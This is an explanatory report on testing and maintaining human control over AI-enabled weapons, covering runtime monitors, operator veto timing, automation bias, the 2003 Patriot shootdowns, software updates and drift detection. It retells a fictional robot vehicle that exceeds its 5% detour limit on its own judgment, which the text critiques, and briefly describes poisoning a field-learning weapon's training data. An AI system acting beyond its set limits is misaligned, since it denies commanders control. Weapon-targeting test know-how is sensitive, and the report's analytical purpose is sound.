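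The difficulty of proving how a large neural network will behave is a good reason to keep the monitor simple. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of small experimental collision-avoidance networks, with five inputs and 300 internal units each, but an image classifier has many thousands of inputs. A larger obstacle is that a proof needs a precise specification, and nobody can write a formula that covers the appearance of every civilian lorry.

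### Why a monitor cannot recognise a wrong target

Suppose the munition gives a civilian lorry a score of 0.97 for "tank". The lorry is inside the permitted area, ten minutes of the permitted time remain and nobody has ordered an abort. A monitor that checks only position, time and abort orders will let the attack continue, because it has no information about what the vehicle is.

Giving the monitor its own image classifier would help little if it used the same camera and training pictures as the weapon's classifier, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes. To catch a wrong target, the monitor needs better information than the weapon's classifier has, such as a list of hospital locations, signals from friendly vehicles or data from a different type of sensor. Reifschneider's port-defence system similarly used a boat's movement to check the camera's label.

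This information also has gaps. A list of hospitals may leave out a clinic that opened in a school last week. Civilian lorries do not carry military transponders, so the absence of a friendly signal does not show that a vehicle is hostile. A monitor that classifies objects can also misclassify them, and testers have to measure its errors as they do the seeker's.

Limits on area and time still reduce the harm that a poor classifier can do. A monitor can keep the munition inside an empty two-kilometre square for 30 minutes. But if a civilian lorry drives in during that time and the seeker classifies it as a tank, the monitor will not prevent the attack.

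## Testing human control

When a wrong target gets past the runtime monitor, the last check may be a person watching a screen. In September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). To find out whether human approval is enough for a particular weapon, testers have to define control by things they can observe.

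### Competing accounts of control

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify which levels are appropriate. Many states and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two ideas behind this phrase: that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer signals them to, without understanding the situation, does not have control.

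*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that existing definitions of human control share: operators have enough training and clear information, they can intervene in time, the weapon behaves predictably and reliably, and someone is accountable for it throughout its life. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so the amount of judgement and control required can vary with the situation.

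Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with command. A commander would give a machine a mission's purpose and some limits, and the machine would decide how to carry it out, as a junior officer does. They argue that direct control wastes the machine's speed and relies on a radio link that an enemy can jam. In their fictional example, a robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier has orders to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, and the robot's message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander later approves the decision.

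The robot's choice looks sensible in the story because it harmed nobody. A munition that searched slightly outside its permitted area for the sake of the mission would break the US rule that it must instead end the attack or get more input from its operator. Testers would also struggle to score such a weapon, because they could not easily tell initiative from disobedience.

The fictional robot also takes spoken orders. A weapon without language cannot interpret a commander's purpose, so the commander has to enter an area, a time limit and a list of target types. Hepworth and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Devitt that suits such weapons better. In it, the commander approves a set of bounded actions for different situations in advance, much as a patient signs an advance care directive. Testers can then create each situation and check whether the weapon does what the commander approved.

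These accounts disagree about how much a person has to do, but testers can take the same measurements for all of them:

| Part of control | What testers can measure |
|---|---|
| What the operator knows before activation | How often the operator correctly predicts what the weapon will attack, ignore or abort |
| What the operator sees during operation | How often the operator can correctly state what the weapon is tracking and what it will do next |
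| What the operator can stop | How often the weapon obeys a stop order at each stage of an attack |
| How long this takes | The time from a target's appearance on the display until the stop order takes effect, compared with the time available |

### The time available for a veto

Suppose a ship's gun shows its crew a target and fires eight seconds later unless someone vetoes the attack. The operator needs five seconds to understand the display and three to decide, and the order takes one second to reach the gun and stop it. The veto takes effect after nine seconds, one second after the gun starts firing, so the crew has a veto button but cannot use it in time to prevent the attack.

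Engineers could improve the display so that the operator understands it in three seconds, which would bring the total down to seven. They could also try to detect the target earlier. Against a missile flying at 300 metres per second, two more seconds of warning require the radar to detect it 600 metres farther away. A commander can also make some decisions in advance, for example by ruling out fire into a sector that friendly aircraft use.

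An average of seven seconds is still too slow. If the total time is normally distributed across attempts with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about a quarter of vetoes will arrive too late. The crew needs about 9.5 seconds for 95% of vetoes to arrive in time. Testers should therefore report the slowest operators' times as well as the average.

If the operator responds too late, the weapon follows its default. A gun that fires unless somebody vetoes the shot may hit a friendly aircraft, while one that waits for approval may let a missile through. The same crew with the same reaction times can therefore make very different mistakes under the two arrangements, so test results from one do not carry over to the other.

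### An experiment with deliberate errors

Testers can measure how well operators catch mistakes by inserting known errors into a series of nominations. Suppose operators of the tank-hunting munition see 200 nominations on the real display, under the real time limit, and in 20 of them the vehicle is not a tank. The operators do not know how many errors there are or when they will appear.

If the operators veto 14 of the 20 wrong nominations, they have caught 70%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the operators could miss anywhere from one in eight errors to more than half. To estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points, the team needs about 80 wrong nominations, which means 800 nominations in total at the same error rate. The team should spread the errors over many operators, because a test with only one would mostly measure that person's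 performance.

A veto counts only if it arrives in time to stop the attack. If four of the 14 vetoes came after the munition could no longer break off its dive, the operators stopped ten of the 20 wrong attacks, or 50%. Testers also have to count vetoes of real tanks. If the operators veto nine of the 180 correct nominations, that rate is 5%.

These rates show how much the operator improves on the seeker's accuracy. On the road where one vehicle in 100 is a tank, 32% of the seeker's nominations were right. An operator who vetoes 70% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the right ones would raise that to about 60%, so about two in five attacks would still hit something other than a tank.

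The choice of errors used in a test can make operators look better at catching mistakes than they are. A clear picture of a bus labelled "tank" is easy to reject. The weapon's own mistakes are more likely to involve blurred, distant or half-hidden vehicles, which also confuse people looking at the same picture. Testers should therefore take the errors from the weapon's earlier trials where they can.

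An error rate of one in ten may also keep operators unusually alert. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate classifier can therefore make operators worse at catching its remaining mistakes. If the real weapon makes one wrong nomination in 100, a realistic test with 20 errors needs 2,000 nominations. Testers could spread these over long shifts with many crews.

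A comparison group should judge the same scenes without seeing the machine's nominations. If that group recognises 18 of the 20 vehicles as civilian, but people who see the label "tank" reject only 14, the label may be misleading operators who could otherwise have spotted the error.

### Workload, awareness and trust

Operators may miss an error because they are too busy to look, misunderstand the display, or trust the machine too much. Each cause needs a different remedy, but testers cannot tell which one applied from the number of vetoes.

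Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar strains. Operators fill it in afterwards, so it cannot show when they became overloaded. Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity give a continuous record, but a racing heart may reflect fear or exertion rather than mental work. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual calls for both cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. It also requires a "workload" measure, but defines this as the amount of work the system can handle, so a good score does not mean the crew is coping.

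*FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling groups of drones, describes three levels of situational awareness: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. A gun operator might notice an aircraft, realise that it is descending towards a friendly airfield, and expect it to turn away within 20 seconds. Testers can pause a simulation, blank the screen and ask about each level. An operator who can locate the aircraft but cannot predict its turn has reached the first level but not the third.

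Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier but less reliable, because someone who has missed a vehicle does not know they missed it. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used such ratings with 18 people who monitored ground vehicles and drones through visual displays, touch signals or both. The ratings can help designers compare displays, but testers also need to check them against ground truth.

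Operators' decisions are a better measure of their trust in a weapon than their answers to a questionnaire. If they accept 98% of its correct target nominations but also 90% of the wrong ones, they trust it too much. Operators who veto half of the correct nominations trust it too little, and the weapon may be useless in a fight. Good training should widen the gap between how often operators accept correct nominations and how often they accept wrong ones.

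Testers need trained operators because volunteers may misread an unfamiliar display. Training can also teach people to trust the weapon too much, a problem that an experiment with volunteers could miss. Testers need to study operators when they are tired, because crews have to work at the end of a long night, and when they are surprised, because a crew that expects one kind of threat may misread another. A crew that has seen a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will watch for the next one, so testing 20 surprises may require 20 crews.

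### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was flying straight towards them.

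Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado by its flight profile and its failure to answer an electronic identification signal. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew had few ways to check the symbol. They interrogated the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, most likely because the transponder's power supply had failed without warning the pilots. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to read it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

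The crew had about one minute to decide. *lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, on the Australian Army website The Cove, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, including the interceptor's flight. Either way, the crew had far longer than the gun operator in the earlier example, but they lacked independent information. Waiting might still have saved the Tornado, because the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

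The US investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A person decided to fire, yet the attack killed two allies. It would have passed a test that checked only whether a human had approved the launch.

According to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later but did not shoot it down. This appears to be the incident the Defense Science Board describes in which a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. About a week after that, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The board's summary indicates that Patriot classified one of the two aircraft it shot down as an anti-radiation missile and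 the other as a ballistic missile.

The Army knew from exercises that its identification equipment was unreliable. An Army briefing described "too many points of failure", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the fault permanently. More transponder trials would have added little, since the department had not acted on the results it already had.

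The briefing recommended operating Patriot manually, and the Defense Science Board wanted more operator involvement and control. Those changes give a crew more chances to stop an attack, but the crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed better information to use them well. Testers could check a proposed fix by recreating the circumstances of that attack. A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder would descend at night towards a battery that had no data link and whose crew expected ballistic missiles. Testers would count how many crews held fire, then repeat the test after engineers had restored the link or narrowed the classification criteria. Congress asked the Army for test results that verified its fixes, with yearly updates until it had solved the problem.

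### Evidence on automation bias

People show automation bias when they accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. They may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Experiments with military participants are still rare.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI system or a human analyst, and made it right or wrong at random.

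On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The totals of 516 and 1,592 include trials in which the AI's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated switching rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

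The result is encouraging, but it does not establish that military training caused the difference. The public averaged 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets averaged 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures measure skill only roughly. They also collected the public data in 2022 and the cadet data in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

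Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. The count probably includes many people who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it, which is not aversion. The 236 cadets each saw five easy pictures, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included AI advice of any kind. The analysis covers 516 trials, almost the same number, so it seems to include those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer.

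Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still under test. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so they gave no information about whether the advice was right. Operators may trust a weapon more because they have heard that it passed its tests, even in conditions that the tests did not cover. A briefing for operators should include the conditions in which the weapon failed.

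The experiment could not measure how often people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, and its participants knew that no one would die. They also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A weapon's display usually shows the machine's answer first. The operator then has no earlier judgement to defend, so automation bias may be stronger in real use than in the experiment.

Operators' distrust of a machine can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Tests should therefore include scenarios in which the machine is right and the operator's first impression is wrong.

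### Supervising many weapons at once

An operator who can control one munition may not be able to control ten. Researchers estimate how many one person can supervise, known as fan-out, by dividing the time each munition can operate without attention by the time each interaction takes. If each munition nominates a vehicle as a target about once a minute and the operator needs eight seconds to judge it, fan-out is 60 / 8 = 7.5, so one person could in theory supervise seven munitions.

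Nominations arrive at uneven intervals, however. If the seven munitions make them at random moments, there is a 58% chance that at least one other nomination will arrive during the eight seconds the operator spends on the first, and have to wait. If each munition attacks after eight seconds unless somebody vetoes the attack, the operator will miss some deadlines even though the average workload looks manageable. This would be worse if several munitions detected a convoy at the same time, so testers should include bursts of nominations.

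Changes in the number of drones also affect operators' performance. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second videos of simulated swarms with between 4 and 24 drones. One drone disappeared partway through each video, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload. Compared with when the swarm size had not changed, accuracy was lower when a swarm had eight more drones than the previous one and higher when it had eight fewer. Changes of two drones made little difference to accuracy, but after a small decrease people tended to report a higher workload than the new size would normally cause.

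The participants were civilians recruited online, and none had to judge a target, so the study cannot establish a safe number of munitions per operator. It does give testers a reason to vary the number during a trial, because a crew that copes with 16 drones from the start may not cope when a second unit suddenly hands over eight.

Real swarms may also need several people to run them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes field experiments for OFFSET, a DARPA swarm programme, in which a team divided its work among five roles, including a commander, an operator and an engineer who monitored the vehicles' condition. The commander set the mission but did not direct the swarm personally. A test with only one person would not reveal communication failures within such a team, such as an operator continuing an attack because the commander's order to stop has not arrived.

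### Weapons that lose contact after launch

Some weapons cannot receive a veto after launch. A radar-hunting drone, for example, may have no link to its crew, or an enemy may jam the link. The commander then has to exercise control before launch by choosing the area, the time limit and the types of target. Madison and colleagues list precisely defined objectives, targets and restrictions among the requirements for human control.

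Testers can calculate the effect of such limits. Suppose one civilian lorry passes through the area every 20 minutes on average, and the seeker misclassifies 2% of lorries as tanks. In 30 minutes the munition would encounter an average of 1.5 lorries, so it would have about a 3% chance of attacking one. If the commander shortens the flight to five minutes, the risk falls to about 0.5%. The calculation depends on an accurate traffic estimate, so it would no longer be valid if a stream of refugees were using the same road.

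Commanders therefore need to predict what the weapon will meet and what it will do, and testers can score those predictions. Before a mission, army subordinates already explain their plan to the commander in a "back brief", which exposes misunderstandings. A weapon without language cannot give a back brief, but the commander can tell the test team what the weapon will attack, what it will ignore, where it will fly and how likely each outcome is. The team records these predictions before launch and then compares them with what happened.

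Suppose commanders launch a radar-hunting drone in 20 trials and say each time that they are 90% sure it will attack only the intended radar. It does so in 13 trials, or 65%. If the true rate were 90%, a result that low would occur about once in 400 such tests, so the commanders are overconfident.

The Brier score combines the size of all such errors. For each trial, testers subtract the stated probability from 1 if the event happened and from 0 if it did not, square the difference, and then take the average. Lower scores are better:

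(13 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.9²) / 20 = 0.29

Someone who gave a probability of 50% every time would score 0.25. The commanders did worse than that, although the drone did what they expected in most trials.

The trials need to include changes after launch. Without warning the commander, testers can drive a bus into the area, switch off the intended radar or turn on a civilian transmitter. They can also compare flights of 5, 15 and 30 minutes. If predictions hold for five-minute flights but fail for 15-minute ones, the commander has reason to set a time limit well below 15 minutes. New commanders should take part alongside the drone's usual experts, since the developer's regular test officer may have learned the drone's behaviour over hundreds of flights.

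Critics can object that predicting a weapon's behavior well does not amount to controlling it. If a school bus stops beside the target radar after launch, a commander may see it but be unable to stop the attack. The commander then lacks the ability to intervene in time, which is one of the four common elements of meaningful human control.

Defenders can reply that armies have accepted the same limitation for centuries. A gunner cannot call back a shell, but still controls where it lands by choosing the direction and range. Keeping a person involved up to the moment of attack also does not guarantee a better result. In 2015 US forces mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban target and bombed it, killing 42 people.

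The comparison with artillery holds only for some uses. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, close to a point that the gunner chose. A loitering munition may choose an object half an hour later, anywhere in its area. The prior limits can reasonably be called control if tests show that commanders can predict the munition's attacks about as well as gunners predict where shells will fall. Tests might show this for a five-minute flight over empty desert. Commanders are unlikely to predict that well on a 30-minute flight over a town, where traffic and people keep moving. Jamming may make a veto impossible there, as Hepworth and colleagues argue. This would explain why an army wants a weapon that works without a veto, but it would not give the commander any more control over what the weapon attacks.

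## Checking the weapon after it is fielded and updated

Trials before approval cover one version of a weapon, and they can include only the enemy methods and surroundings that testers know about. The weapon, the enemy's methods and the surroundings can all change once troops have the weapon, so Directive 3000.09 requires retesting after changes. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires operational testing to keep pace with an AI model's development and to continue while the weapon is in service.

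### How an approved weapon stops working

An enemy can make a weapon unreliable without anyone altering it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that the Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, he said, the rate was 6% because Russian forces had adapted their jamming. The Washington Post reported on a Ukrainian assessment that described a slower fall, to below 10% over several months. Repeating the shell's original trials without the new jamming would not have revealed the problem.

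Troops may also use a weapon outside its operating envelope. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. GAO found in 1992 that the battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours, much longer than the Army had expected. A small rounding error in the software's timekeeping grew as the computer ran. After 100 hours the clock was wrong by about a third of a second, which shifted the radar's search area for the missile by 687 metres.

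An earlier software change had made the rounding error more dangerous. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion in some parts of the program but not in others. Before the change, the software compared two times that were wrong by nearly the same amount, so most of the error cancelled out. Afterwards, it sometimes subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

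The Army learned of the fault from Israeli data on 11 February. Engineers had corrected software ready on the 16th, but it did not reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack. In the meantime, the Army warned crews about "very long run times" without telling them how long was too long. Restarting the computer every few hours would have prevented the error from building up, so a clear temporary limit on run time could have been as valuable as the update.

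### One update, step by step

Suppose an enemy starts welding metal cages over its tanks, and the tank-hunting munition begins to miss them. Engineers add 4,000 pictures of caged tanks to the training data and retrain the classifier.

The team first lists exactly what changed. The manual requires test plans to state when and how often developers train a model, and to track versions of both the model and its data. Retraining can alter nearly every number in a neural network, so a note that 4,000 pictures were added does not fully describe the change. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different classifiers. The team has to identify the exact compressed file that will run on the munition's small processor and check whether the new classifier is slower.

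The next step is to decide which earlier evidence still applies:

| Earlier evidence | Does it apply to the new version? |
|---|---|
| Warhead and fuse trials | Yes, because neither part changed |
| Steering and flight range | Yes, if the new classifier needs no more time or battery power |
| Runtime monitor tests | Mostly, but the team should repeat those that depend on timing |
| Detection and false-positive rates | No |
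| Complete engagements | Only for the stages before the classifier affects the flight |
| Operators' success at catching errors | No, if the new version makes different mistakes |

Operators who have learned that the munition confuses tractors with tanks may not notice when it starts to confuse buses with tanks instead.

The team then runs regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. The cheapest method is to replay stored recordings through the old and updated versions. The manual lists this kind of comparison, called differential testing, in which testers treat disagreements between similar programs as signs of a fault.

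Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 civilian vehicles. The old version wrongly nominates 200 of them as targets, and the new one 150. The new version may have corrected 120 of the old errors and made 70 new ones. If most of those 70 are ambulances, the update could be more dangerous even though it makes fewer mistakes. Testers therefore need to examine the new errors individually.

With 300 images of each vehicle and 0.05 seconds per image, the replay takes about 42 hours on one of the munition's processors, or just over four hours on ten. Under the manual, testers are to automate regression tests as far as possible, and a replay like this can run overnight. However, if the new version would have turned left where the old one didn't, the recording doesn't contain what its camera would have captured next, so the team still needs simulated flights and then real ones.

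Field failures should also become permanent test cases. According to the manual, the independent test set should grow over time, but testers have to keep part of it secret.

### How many trials reveal a worse version

Suppose the approved version succeeds in 99.5% of engagements and an update lowers this to 97%, so the munition fails six times as often. The team flies 59 regression trials and sees no failures. By the zero-failure formula, that result supports a reliability of at least 95%, but it is weak evidence that the update did no harm, because the worse version would pass the same test with probability 0.97⁵⁹, or about 17%.

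To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the team needs 99 trials:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.97) = 98.4, rounded up to 99

This longer test, however, would reject many good updates if one failure were enough for rejection. A version that is still 99.5% reliable has a 39% chance of at least one failure in 99 trials. A test of 208 trials that allows two failures would reject the 97% version 95% of the time and the 99.5% version only 9% of the time. At ten live trials a day, it would take three weeks.

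Repeated attempts weaken any of these tests. If engineers submit four versions, each 97% reliable, there is a 52% chance that at least one will get through 59 trials without a failure. With ten versions, the chance is 84%. The test report should therefore include the rejected versions, so the official who approves the update can see how many attempts it took.

### Approval and release

Who approves the update depends on how much it changes the weapon. An update that teaches the weapon to recognise caged tanks leaves the mission and the type of target unchanged, so the programme's own officials could probably approve it. Adding rocket launchers as a second type of target might require both senior reviews again. Somebody in the programme first has to judge how large the change is, and people under pressure to release an update have a reason to call it small.

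Small changes can also add up. If each of 20 updates lowers reliability by 0.2 percentage points, a test of any one update is unlikely to detect the decline, but together they reduce reliability from 99.5% to 95.5%. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the originally approved version as well as the previous one.

A gradual release limits the damage from a fault that testing missed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million of its customers' computers. An armed force could instead load new software on one unit's munitions, check the results, and then update the rest. The manual requires testers to support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Testers also need to check that these fallbacks work, because an old classifier may not work with a new radio or camera driver.

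### Getting data back from a weapon that destroys itself

Monitoring begins with a record of which software version each munition carried, because without it analysts can't tell whether an update caused a change. The munition's decision log should also include the weather and any action by the operator or runtime monitor.

A summary sent before impact, with a small picture of the nominated vehicle and its scores, might be five kilobytes, which a slow link of 100 kilobits per second could transmit in 0.4 seconds. The ground station can save the summary, or another drone can relay it. A protected memory chip might survive the explosion, but it would usually land on the enemy's side of the front, where it could help the enemy understand the weapon.

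Jamming will still destroy some records, and analysts should report how many are missing. If 100 launches produce 70 usable records and three of them show an attack on the wrong vehicle, the rate of such attacks across all 100 launches could be anywhere from 3% to 33%. To get complete data, testers can take munitions at random from storage, replace the warhead with a recorder, and fly them near the front.

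The contract must also let the buyer share the data. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that GAO reviewed federal purchases of AI in April 2026 and counted early testing and continuous evaluation among the main challenges. In one case, the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some model outputs with its partners because it had not secured the rights in the original contract. A military that makes the same mistake might be unable to give a weapon's records to its own independent testers.

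### Detecting drift without ground truth

Drift is a gradual change in a model's inputs or performance after fielding. The manual requires testers to enable "timely detection" of data drift. But in combat they rarely know what each vehicle really was, so they have to look for indirect signs, such as darker images, lower scores, more disagreement between the camera and the infrared seeker, or more vetoes by operators.

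The number of nominations is one such sign. In the earlier example, a seeker that examined 1,000 vehicles, ten of them tanks, nominated about 29. That number would usually vary between about 19 and 40 by chance alone. If the seeker nominates 60, something has probably changed, but the count does not show whether more tanks have arrived or the seeker is making more mistakes.

A steady count of nominations can also be misleading. If all the tanks leave and the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 2.9%, the seeker will still nominate about 29 vehicles, none of which will be tanks.

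Analysts need some ground truth, even if it covers only a small sample. They could check a random sample of the weapon's target nominations against pictures from a reconnaissance drone that flew closer. They could also park a captured tank and several lorries behind their own lines and fly an unarmed munition past them every week. This tests the seeker in current weather and light, although the vehicles may lack the enemy's latest camouflage.

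Adding more warning signs also produces more false alarms. If analysts track 20 independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 18%. Analysts are likely to ignore alerts they don't have time to investigate.

### When to withdraw a weapon

Waiting for accidents is a slow way to find a fault. Suppose the share of attacks that hit the wrong target rises from 1% to 3%, and a force launches 50 munitions a month. The force still has a 22% chance of going a month without hitting a wrong target. Even if the rate had stayed at 1%, it would have a 39% chance of hitting at least one.

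The manual requires programme managers to set criteria in advance for further testing after fielding, and requires testers to support measures such as automatic alerts. It does not set a failure rate at which troops must stop using a weapon. Commanders could respond to a drift warning by requiring an operator to approve each attack until analysts have checked a sample. A confirmed attack on a civilian or friendly vehicle should lead to stronger action, such as suspending autonomous attacks by every munition with the same software, because they may all share the fault.

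Withdrawing the weapon may deprive troops of something they need. Returning to the previous version can also be dangerous if engineers replaced it because the enemy had learned to jam it. A less drastic choice is to reduce the operating envelope, for example by banning attacks at night if the new errors occur only then. The Army made a similar choice when it stopped using Patriot's automatic mode but kept the weapon.

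### Updates in Ukraine

Drone software changes much faster in Ukraine than in a peacetime programme. Patt told Congress that a new weapon there works at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. The British government said in June 2025 that drone technology at the front was evolving every six weeks on average. Both figures describe the pace of adaptation rather than the number of software releases.

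Ukraine's Ministry of Defence approves drone models for military use through a procedure called codification, which the government has simplified during the war. Many units also have workshops where technicians reprogram radios, change parts and fly the drones before sending them to the front. Public accounts contain far less about checks between software versions, and they rarely include the number of regression flights or the name of the person who could have rejected an update.

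Makers often claim that they can release an update within days or even hours. This is plausible, since a programmer can quickly change a few lines of code and send them to a unit, but a fast release is not evidence that anyone tested the change. Performance claims are also hard to check. In a 2025 paper for CSIS, Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The difference is large enough to suggest a real benefit, but the figures don't compare this month's version with last month's.

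Combat data could show whether an update changed the weapon's hit rate if units recorded the version used in every launch. A drop from 75% to 50% should become clear after about 55 launches of each version. Detecting a drop from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 launches of each. One unit that launches 50 drones a week would need almost a year to do that, but a force that combined records from many units could do it much faster. Analysts would learn little about attacks on civilian vehicles from the hit rate unless they also investigated the misses.

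The US Army is trying to make its own updates faster. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes how an Army research centre worked with an operational unit to adapt target-recognition software for new drone missions. The Army also plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Soldiers can quickly report that the software missed a tank they could see. Their feedback is less useful for measuring rare mistakes, because that requires testing the software on a large set of vehicles known to be civilian.

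In wartime, three weeks of regression flights could use up half the time before the next countermeasure appears. Testers could sensibly compromise by matching the amount of testing to the likely harm. An update that changes only the radio frequency could go out after a short test, including a check that stop orders still work, because its most likely failure is a lost drone. A change to target selection needs the full replay and more flights, even in wartime, because its failures can kill civilians.

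### What GAO found in ten Pentagon projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, gives some evidence of whether the Pentagon plans to monitor its AI after deployment. GAO examined one project from each of ten parts of the department, such as the military services. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, so not all were weapons.

According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six responsible-AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and include real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

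EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the other seven officials expected monitoring to continue. Its account of the four projects is harsher, reporting that none of their requirements matched the tenets. The difference matters because a project that meets some tenets has a better starting point than one that meets none.

The four projects that reported no risks may deserve more attention than the six that identified some, because a team that looks carefully should find risks in almost any military AI. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because the 2024 manual requires a monitoring plan as part of the test strategy. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that some projects were at an early stage, when officials may not yet have written such a plan. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department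 instruction.

Ten projects can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO did not choose its ten at random. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The answers are also old, since EconoTimes dates the survey to between 12 June and 14 August 2025, more than a year before publication.

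GAO's findings about staffing do not depend on the sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the department's Responsible AI Division, whose job includes testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a period that covered much of the survey. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix both problems, but KJZZ reports that it had not carried them out by 22 October.

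Monitoring delays fielding much less than extra trials would, because most of the work takes place after troops have the weapon. With monitoring, engineers could also learn sooner that an enemy has found a countermeasure. The risks of moving too slowly, which Hegseth argued in January "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", are therefore a weak reason to neglect it.

### Weapons that learn in the field

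Engineers can collect combat data, retrain the classifier at a base and release a new version, as in the caged-tank example. The weapon could also use the data to change its own classifier during operations. This is much harder to test, because the weapon may then attack a vehicle using a classifier that testers have not approved.

If 100 munitions each learn from different scenes, they become 100 different versions. Flying 59 trials of each would take 5,900 flights, and the results would be out of date as soon as the munitions learned something new. The manual requires testers to characterise unexpected behaviour as a system learns from its inputs, but this does not reduce the number of flights needed.

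The weapon also lacks correct answers to learn from. If it labels a lorry as a tank and then trains on that label, it may become more confident in the mistake. An enemy could exploit this by repeatedly driving tanks covered in green tarpaulins past the weapon without firing. If the weapon learned to treat these vehicles as harmless, the enemy could attack with tanks covered the same way.

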